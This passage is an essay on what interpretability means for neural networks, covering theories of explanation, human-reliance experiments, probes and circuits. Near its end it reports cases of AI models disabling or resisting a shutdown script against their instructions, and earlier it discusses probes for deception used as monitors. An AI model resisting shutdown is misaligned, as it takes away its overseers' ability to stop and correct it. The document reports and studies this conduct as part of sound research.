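On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features but still accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Good scores on measures like this are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

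*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) randomises the labels instead. It tests whether a direction in a model represents a cue by erasing the direction and measuring the effect. A direction fitted to shuffled labels, which should represent nothing, reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. None of the three models met the study's standard for calling the direction specific to the cue. One could settle the case of Kennedy's horoscope in a similar way, by giving the astrologer other people's birth charts, without names, and seeing whether the method "explains" their deaths on 22 November 1963 equally well.

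A parasite feature could pass a random-baseline test, because it joins two directions that the trained model really has, and an untrained model may well lack one of them. Erasing the feature is the better test in that case.

### Fixing the question in advance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to declare three things, which it combines into an "interpretability task":

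- μ, the questions about the network that the explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts;
- E, the kinds of explanation allowed, such as circuits or linear probes;
- D, the measure of error.

The best explanation is then the member of E with the lowest average error over μ. No fact about the network determines which task to choose, and the paper says that there is no single correct explanation of a network. But once someone has chosen a task, how well each candidate does is a matter of fact, though several may tie.

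This fits van Fraassen's theory well. Together, μ and E fill much of the role of his topic, contrast class and relevance relation, and D provides the scoring rule he never gave. The approach also fills the gap that Lloyd and Anderson's reply leaves where the science is unsettled. Researchers who disagree about whether networks encode information linearly can each declare a class of maps, then check whether the other's results pass the tests on new names and untrained networks.

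Declaring a task does not by itself prevent abuse, since a researcher can choose one on which a favourite explanation is bound to win. The paper's answer is that readers will at least be able to see this. A relation like Kitcher's would stand out because nobody could write it down without naming the answer. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that a researcher whose claim falls short can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

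None of this restricts what people may ask. The refused applicant can ask about savings and the length of the loan, and the engineer can ask about units. A true answer can still be useless to the applicant, as in the example of the location of Paris. But if the applicant asks what change to the application would have led to an approval, anyone can test a proposed answer by making that change to the inputs and running the network again. The result will be the same whoever asked.

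## Trust, causality, transferability and informativeness as aims

An answer to the applicant's question about what would have led to an approval is easy to test because the question makes clear what the answer is for. People who want interpretability often state its purpose much more loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016), a computer scientist and not the Peter Lipton who proposed the difference condition, found five aims, or desiderata, in the research literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. These aims call for different explanations, which is one reason he denies that interpretability is a single concept.

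### What accuracy leaves out

The usual way to score a model uses only its predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers that anyone who also wants an explanation must care about something the score leaves out. For example, a company that uses a model to choose between job applicants wants its decisions to be ethical and legal as well as good for productivity, and all of these aims together are hard to express as a number to maximise.

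Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue more generally that we need interpretability when we have specified a problem incompletely. An incomplete specification is different from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure where a missile is can calculate how large the error might be, but a lender that wants a "fair" classifier may be unable to list in advance everything that would make it unfair. Doshi-Velez and Kim say we can do without explanations if mistakes do little harm or if a system has proved itself in use, and they give postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

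This shows when people have reason to want an explanation, but an explanation exposes a gap only to someone who can recognise it. Lipton describes a model, built by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. A doctor who saw this would suspect something was wrong, while a programmer with no medical knowledge might not.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation:

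| Evaluation | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation's help |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people doing a simpler task | People use the explanation to predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A researcher checks how few inputs a model uses |

The third kind relies on a proxy, and they consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something useful. Research on circuits mostly uses proxies, such as the share of Mary's lead that a circuit preserves. A high share doesn't show that the circuit would help anyone do anything.

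Lipton also separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. A model can be transparent because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because we understand the training algorithm well enough to prove things about it. The invented lender's network is transparent in the first two ways, since one unit stands for a long loan and the other for low savings. Lipton's examples of post-hoc explanation include written justifications, heatmaps and lists of similar cases.

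Circuits fall on both sides of this division. Researchers find them in trained models, so they are post-hoc in the usual sense, but they are meant to show how the model works. Lipton accepts that the division isn't absolute. He worries most about explanations tuned to satisfy an audience, because they can be plausible but misleading. He compares them to university admissions decisions that cited "leadership" while disguising racial or gender discrimination.

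### Trust

Trust can mean confidence that a model is usually accurate, in which case test results are enough without an explanation. It can also mean feeling at ease with the model, which even a false explanation could produce. A more useful sense, which Lipton also discusses, concerns which cases the model gets right. The person who asks for an explanation has an output in front of them and wants to know whether to accept it. In van Fraassen's terms, the contrast is between the output being right and its being wrong, so an explanation that would sound just as good for a wrong output doesn't help.

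*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments on this. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a simple weighted sum. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw the weights or did not.

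In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since their own estimates were worse than the model's.

The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the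 model, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that people who saw the weights had too much information to take in and so overlooked how strange the apartment was.

Yet the researchers had used those same weights to set the trap. Seeing the weights helped someone looking for the model's weaknesses but hindered someone trying to value an apartment, as we would expect if an explanation's usefulness depends on the question being asked.

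Recent experiments mostly test explanations that language models write. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made people significantly more accurate. Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came when the model was wrong.

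Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. These are the percentages of questions that participants got right:

| What the chatbot provided | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
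| Answer and links to sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| All three | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations alone raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so on these figures they would raise overall accuracy if the chatbot were right more than about 30% of the time. But people would do better because they deferred more to a good source, not because they got better at spotting mistakes. Links to sources helped whether the chatbot was right or wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

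Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles:

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

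The answer made people more accurate and the explanation only made them more confident.

The same researchers found the opposite with logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Participants scored 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% when it also gave a written explanation, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large. A likely reason is that a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which is much harder with a description of a visual pattern.

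In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose science and mathematics problems that their participants could not check. They call a model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, "persuasive but not informative". Their figures are more favourable to the traces, implying that they raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76%, but of wrong answers only from about 53% to 55%. From the same starting points, explanations that argued only for the answer raised the rates to 75% and about 58%. Explanations that argued both sides produced rates of 68% and about 47%, the only clear fall in acceptance of wrong answers. However, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even that fall could be due to chance.

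None of these studies gave people a circuit. A mechanistic explanation could in principle help with trust, because it can distinguish cases in which the model's outputs look alike. For example, if Claude's "known entities" feature is active for a name Claude knows nothing about, Claude's answer is probably made up. Most users could not read such a feature themselves, so someone would have to turn it into a warning, like the message about the odd apartment.

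### Causality

Scientists sometimes study a model hoping to learn about the world. Lipton's example is a simple regression that shows a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. He warns that a model trained to predict learns associations, which may not reflect causes, and suggests using interpretation to generate hypotheses that experiments can test.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a causal model, with its units as the variables and its weights as the mechanisms that connect them. Activation patching investigates these internal causes. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "causality" differently, to mean that when changing an input changes the model's prediction, the same change will happen in the real system.

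The model that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows how much a feature's effect on a prediction can differ from its effect on a patient. Patients with asthma were less likely to die because doctors treated them more aggressively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary care leads to death in 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care reduces the second figure to 5%. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, an accurate model will predict 5% for them and 10% for the others. Changing the model's input from "no asthma" to "asthma" then lowers the predicted risk by 5 points, even though asthma raises the actual risk by 10 points in a patient who stays on ordinary care.

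If this model were a neural network, a circuit could trace every step from the asthma input to the lower score, and every intervention on the circuit could have the predicted effect. The circuit would correctly explain to the developer why the model gave this patient a low score, but it could not explain to the doctor why patients with asthma die less often, because the model had no information about treatment. The two questions have different topics, and the doctor's also needs a different relevance relation, under which what happened in the hospital counts as relevant.

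Even a single weight can mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world. Lipton notes that a linear model may associate vaccination with either more or less flu, depending on whether its inputs identify older people, infants and people with weak immune systems.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration distinguish plausibility from fidelity in their tests of heatmaps for medical images. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts know, and has high fidelity if it agrees with what the model did. They used artificial mammograms, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. Heatmaps from Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than those from Eigen CAM. This alone doesn't show that Ablation CAM describes the model better. If a classifier relied on a mark left by the scanner, a faithful heatmap would highlight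 the mark and look wrong to a radiologist.

The gap closes when the model itself makes the decision. The causes inside the invented lender's network are also the causes of the refusal, so an applicant who wants a different decision needs to know only them. Whether the applicant would repay the loan is a separate matter. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same. This can raise their credit score without making them better able to repay. If enough people do it, the score will predict repayment less well than it did in testing.

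### Transferability

Someone who deploys a model wants to know whether it will work in conditions that differ from the test conditions. The pneumonia model would have failed badly if a hospital had used it to decide whom to treat first, because patients with asthma would have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is one of several works to suggest that studying a model's internal components could help it handle unfamiliar inputs. It proposes identifying the components that matter on those inputs and making the model rely on them. However, researchers find a circuit by using particular examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to be predictive on new examples, but also describes it as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An explanation that holds for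 new examples of the same kind may therefore fail for examples of another kind.

Huang and colleagues tested whether known mechanisms predict when a language model will be right. In one of their five tasks, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Its internal state encodes whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To judge the model's answer to an unfamiliar question, such as one in lira instead of dollars, they copied these internal values from that question into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar question, it had probably used the usual mechanism for that question, so they predicted that its answer was right.

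They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On unfamiliar inputs, their method improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's own confidence or internal features chosen without knowing what those features did.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed about strings such as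 ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

Some networks had attention heads that tracked whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones at each point in a string. The researchers could identify these heads using only familiar strings, and networks that had them were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Yet one of the two main types of head worked against that rule. When the researchers flattened the attention in networks with this type, the networks followed the rule better.

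The experiment also shows how a causal test can mislead. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who ran the test only on familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered.

These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two studies made different kinds of prediction. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers one model would get right, and a working mechanism is good evidence that an answer will be right. Li and colleagues used a pattern across hundreds of networks to predict which rule a network had learned. A company with one large model usually has no comparable set of networks to check it against.

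*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well five probes for deception transfer to new data. Three had an AUC of 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best scored 0.722 on two new datasets combined. Most of the probes did very well on one of these datasets, in which honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in their instructions, as in training. None scored above 0.706 on the other, a role-playing dataset in which the answers themselves were deceptive. The probes may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive.

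*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when researchers trained them on a base model and applied them, without retraining, to two of its successors. This held across four families of models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But AUC measures only how well a probe ranks requests, and a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Thresholds set on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Anyone using such a probe still has to test it on their own data.

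### Informativeness

People use many models to inform their own decisions. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to publish a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Lipton also notes that an explanation can be informative without revealing anything about how a model works, as when a diagnostic program points a doctor to similar cases.

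How much someone learns from a statement depends on what they knew before. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the invented lender tells three people that it refused an application solely because of the loan's length. The first had thought four explanations equally likely and gains 2 bits. The second had narrowed them down to two and gains 1 bit. The third already knew and gains nothing. We therefore have to specify the listener's background knowledge before we can measure how informative the statement is, much as van Fraassen has to specify K(Q) before he can judge how far an answer favours its topic.

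Bits don't measure usefulness either, as Harding and colleagues meant their example of the thatched roof to show.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people's expertise affects the units they think in. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, so an explanation that uses that group would be shorter for her than for someone who has to learn what belongs in it. They also expect specialists to prefer a larger model that confirms facts they already know, while a hospital ethicist may care only whether the decisions are ethical. The time available matters too, since an explanation that takes hours to understand could suit a scientist but would be useless at a bedside.

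Some evidence suggests that which explanation works best depends on what people already know. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. Reasoning traces or their summaries seemed most helpful to people who were familiar with a problem, while arguments on both sides seemed most helpful to people who doubted they could solve it. These results are only suggestive because each group had 25 people.

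A mechanistic explanation can show which evidence the model has already used, which similar cases can't. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, the doctor with a new blood test needed to know this to avoid counting the same evidence twice. But she would also have needed to know how the enzyme was related to the brain activity. She couldn't have learned that from a circuit, and she couldn't have learned either thing from a list of attention heads.

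The obvious way to score informativeness is to measure what people can do before and after they receive an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close in their third experiment. They recorded each person's estimate before and after the model's prediction and calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates a price at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice accounts for the person's initial estimate, but it measures only how far they moved. Finding out whether they learned anything would also require comparing both estimates with the actual price.

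### From small classifiers to language models

Lipton wrote mainly about models that classify cases or predict a number. Trust, in the sense of knowing when to rely on an output, matters at least as much for language models, which can give an explanation with almost every answer. However, that explanation is usually about the subject of the question rather than the model. Kim and colleagues define explanations in their study as reasons why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave that answer. In a preliminary study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and 9 took its responses to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

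The aim of learning about causes in the world from a model's weights transfers less well to language models. A regression on patient records summarises what happened to patients, whereas a language model's feature for asthma mostly reflects what people have written about asthma. A scientist who wants a hypothesis can also ask the model for one and test it, without reading its weights. Learning about causes inside the model remains a reasonable aim, though it is hard to say how much progress has been made. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and found that differences in their aims and experimental settings make it harder to draw conclusions about how well the method works.

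Transferability has become more important because nobody can test a chatbot on everything people might type. Probes may transfer better in larger models. One group's deception probes scored only 0.706 on role-playing data, while another group's probe scored 0.964 on the same kind of data with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The first group thinks scale is a plausible explanation, although the two probes may have differed in other ways.

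Informativeness could benefit most from the change, because a user can tell a chatbot what they already know and ask about the rest. But an explanation may discourage follow-up questions. When the fictional chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave a correct answer without sources, participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time if the answer had no explanation and 28.2% of the time if it had one.

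## Whether interpretability is one concept

Zachary Lipton found several ideas behind the word "interpretability", and a model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes Lipton's remark that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A list of ten thousand rules may be transparent in the sense that each rule has a plain meaning, but not in the sense that a person can follow the whole calculation. "Make the model more interpretable" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and philosophers disagree about how to complete it.

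### Dropping the word

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that we can mostly do without the concept. She says the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical definition captures the concept. She adds that people tend to want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. In her view, people who speak of a "black box problem" confuse interpretability, which is one possible solution, with the problem they want to solve.

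Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, highlights Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications. A person who answers "why did you say that?" by describing the firing of their neurons has given a cause but no reason, and an account of a network's internal pathways may likewise describe what caused an output without justifying it. Krishnan concedes that none of this is a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

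Krishnan's argument works well for discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues found Claude's preference for some religions by comparing pairs of applications that differed in one sentence, without looking inside the model. The argument works less well for the model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Comparing pairs of invented patients would have exposed that too, but only if someone had thought to test asthma. And a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know how the network treats applications, which is an explanation whatever we call it. Krishnan could reply that the applicant should ask for that specifically. This seems right, but it only removes the general word, and people would still need explanations.

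Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose replacing transparency with "justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability better serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions. In van Fraassen's terms, this changes the topic from the fact that the network refused the loan to the fact that refusing was correct. These two facts can have different explanations. If a network refused an applicant because of their religion, and their debts happened to justify a refusal anyway, the applicant would still have a complaint that the justification doesn't reveal.

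### Explaining first and interpreting afterwards

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) want to keep the word "interpretability" and define it. They think confusion about it comes from treating explanation, understanding and interpretation as the same thing, and they argue that the standard theories of explanation already apply to neural networks.

Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital tried it out. Four theories each supply an explanation:

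- On Hempel's deductive model, one derives an image's category from the weights, the input numbers and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category.
- On his statistical model, the training procedure and the training images explain the network's accuracy by making it probable.
- On Salmon's causal model, one traces the signals from the image through the layers to the output.
- On the more recent "new mechanist" model, one describes the network's parts, what each does, and how the process starts and ends.

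Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity can't make a network less explainable, because a derivation with a billion steps is still a derivation. Complexity can, however, make an explanation harder to understand, and understanding varies from person to person. They therefore define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". They call the original explanation the interpretandum and the resulting one the interpretans, and the process of interpretation shows how the two are related.

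An interpretation is partial if it keeps some part of the original explanation and total if it changes every part. Partial interpretations are most useful when they keep the fact to be explained. An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only some of the original cases. It can also approximate the original, as when a simple model gives nearly the same outputs as the network, or keep the original's structure and put it in more familiar terms.

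The invented lender's network allows a neat local interpretation. The full calculation is

score = max(loan − 2, 0) + max(3 − savings, 0) − 1,

with the loan in years and the savings in thousands of dollars. For loans of at least two years and savings of at most $3,000, this simplifies to

score = loan − savings.

So within this group, the lender refuses anyone whose loan length is a larger number than their savings. The rule is exact and much easier to grasp, but it fails outside the group. By this rule, someone with $10,000 who wants a four-year loan would expect approval, but the lender would refuse because the full score is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.

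Erasmus and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation has to suit its audience. They reply that an explanation nobody understands is bad but still an explanation, and that people learning a subject often explain things they don't yet understand. That answers the view that explanations must produce understanding, but not van Fraassen's view that they must answer a particular question, because the full calculation of a score doesn't do that by itself.

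### Understanding as the target

Páez had already argued that traditional explanations of opaque networks are impossible. Such an explanation has to be true, and he thinks inspecting the weights cannot reveal the true reasons for a particular decision. Understanding does not always require literal truth. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", and a simplified model of a network could help people in the same way.

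Páez adds that audiences matter more here than in science. A physics student can eventually master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist. He has since directly rejected the view of Erasmus and colleagues. He prefers the label "understandable AI" and takes successful use of a system as the mark of understanding it. But he thinks the older pragmatic accounts of explanation, van Fraassen's and Achinstein's, lack any sort of objectivity, and he wants to treat understanding pragmatically instead.

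His pessimism about true explanations now looks too strong, since Anthropic traced part of one particular answer to its causes inside the model by swapping Texas features for California ones. His view of what people want seems better supported, since the applicant has no use for a derivation.

But giving up truth creates a problem that Erasmus and colleagues can solve more easily. The rule "loan − savings" is false in general but helps many applicants. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is also false and easy to understand, and it gives the right sums, but it would probably mislead anyone trying to predict when Claude will make a mistake. To tell a helpful falsehood from a harmful one, somebody has to compare it with what the network does. Páez therefore needs something like the interpretandum of Erasmus and colleagues, even if the audience never sees it.

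### One definition with blanks to fill

Another way to keep the concept is to leave places in its definition for the audience and the purpose, as Nyrup and Robinson do. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, had made a similar proposal. They define interpretability as the level to which an agent gains, and can make use of, the information in a system's explanations and in whatever it reveals about its workings and training data. Who the agent is depends on the case. They distinguish six roles, which in a loan decision might be the following:

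- creators, who build or own the system
- operators, such as the staff who deal with customers
- executors, the senior staff who decide how to act on its outputs
- decision-subjects, the applicants
- data-subjects, the earlier applicants whose records trained it
- examiners, such as a financial regulator

Creators need both explanations of outputs and information about the system's workings. Data-subjects never see the outputs, so only information about the workings helps them. The roles can also conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but a lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the system. Zednik presents a related framework in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). As Erasmus and colleagues describe it, the framework sets out what kinds of knowledge different stakeholders ought to have and treats explanations as the means of acquiring it.

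A definition like this may describe a real concept or only a form that many concepts share. Nyrup and Robinson's comparison with height suggests a real concept, because the different standards for miners and basketball players apply to a single quantity, and anyone who grows 5 centimetres becomes taller by each of them. Usefulness has no such single quantity. Sharpening a knife makes it more useful to a cook and less useful to someone who wants to spread butter, so measuring its usefulness requires knowing what it is for. Interpretability could be like either height or usefulness, depending on what the evidence shows about what happens when an explanation improves.

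Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, expects it to be more like "useful". Yao divides explanations into four kinds, each with its own standard of success. Applied to the invented lender, they look like this:

| Kind | Question | What a good answer achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the network produced this refusal? | It identifies what to change to get a different output |
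| Explication | How can this applicant make sense of the refusal? | The applicant understands |
| Expectation | How does the network generally treat long loans? | It predicts other cases |
| Role | Should a lender use this network at all? | It shows whether the use fits what society expects |

None of the four replaces another, but some depend on others. An explication is no good if it doesn't match the mechanism that a diagnosis would reveal. Yao compares diagnosis with reading an aircraft's flight recorder after a crash. Investigators start with the recorder, but they also need to know about the pilots, the maintenance and the regulations.

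Yao's division is useful, but its categories are less tidy than they look. Yao counts LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic explanations, which expose inner mechanisms, but these methods only relate inputs to outputs. An answer to the "role" question justifies a practice, so it may not be an explanation at all.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, seeks a middle course between treating interpretability as one notion and splitting it into a great many. He classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. This guards against the common mistake of assuming that applicants have no use for a network's inner workings because they only ask about its outputs. For example, the rule "loan − savings" explains outputs, but it came from reading the weights.

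### The meanings of "mechanistic"

One might hope that the narrower field of mechanistic interpretability had a single concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word:

- a narrow technical one, for research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network
- a broad technical one, for any research on a network's internals
- a narrow cultural one, for work by the community that adopted the name
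- a broad cultural one, for all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, when most interpretability research was about images. His colleagues then moved on to language models, where another community was already studying attention, individual units and internal representations. As a result, whether a paper counts as mechanistic can depend on who wrote it. It can also depend on the definition. A probe that reads sentiment from a model's activations is mechanistic under the broad technical definition, but Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own because the model may never use the information the probe finds.

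In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a strict definition under which a mechanistic explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, describe causes and mechanisms, and be falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful to Claude whenever Claude adds correctly, but it isn't explanatorily faithful.

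This definition doesn't mention an audience, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation, unlike a zip file, compresses its subject in a way that helps someone understand it. The whole project rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. A compression that helps a programmer may not help a doctor. On their account, the audience doesn't affect whether an explanation is faithful, but it seems to affect which of several faithful explanations is worth having.

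### Does improving one part improve the others?

Few researchers say which concept they have in mind. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. They want the field to put such foundations first. Deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, but they argue that its predictions gave a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks. They want each paper to say what it explains, to whom and for what use, though they don't ask for one definition of explainability. Krishnan made a similar recommendation.

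The experiments suggest that improving an explanation in one respect often doesn't improve it in others, which counts against treating interpretability as a single quantity. The clearest case is Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study of apartment prices, in which seeing a simple model's weights helped people guess its predictions but could make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

Two methods for reading a language model's intermediate layers show a similar trade-off. The logit lens applies the model's last step early, to show which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens first translates each layer into the format the last step uses, and it learns this translation by training to match the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens extracts relevant information more effectively but skips over more of the intermediate computation.

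Moshkovitz and colleagues add that explanations from sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. They also point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to the person who receives it, for example if they would have to be younger to get a different result.

The parts of interpretability sometimes improve together. Cohen and colleagues' written explanations of law school questions, for example, made people both more accurate and better at overruling a wrong AI. Huang and colleagues used known mechanisms to make better predictions about unfamiliar questions. So the parts do not conflict in principle, but progress on one is weak evidence of progress on another.

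These studies used different models, methods and measures, so they can't show how closely the parts are related in general. Showing that would require experiments that score the same explanations in several ways. Barez and colleagues propose a suitable set of scores. They measure whether an explanation attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether it still holds when the random seed or wording changes, whether the components it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it.

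One could also object that the test is too strict, since we still talk about physical fitness even though strength and endurance don't always improve together. But an employer hiring someone to carry furniture would test for strength rather than rely on a general fitness score. A lender choosing an explanation for its applicants has the same reason to test whether they can act on it.

Even a single part of interpretability, such as faithfulness, may not be a single quantity. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that researchers have tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by randomising the model, altering the input and retraining, and that the same method can pass one test and fail another.

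## What engineers ask of an explanation

When a model behaves in an unwanted way, an engineer wants to know why it does so rather than behaving as its developers intended, and what would change the behaviour. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic is the unwanted behaviour, and the contrast class includes the intended behaviour as the alternative. The relevance relation admits only factors the engineer can act on, such as a line in the prompt, a batch of training data or a direction in the network's activations.

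*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Google DeepMind. While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, and the researchers ended their investigation without looking inside the network.

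The factors an engineer can change depend on their access to the model. Another group, Palisade, found that some Codex coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team guesses that these models may treat the script as another coding puzzle, but it can't investigate because the models are closed. If the guess is right, the developer could change the training, but an outsider could change only the prompt.

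### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

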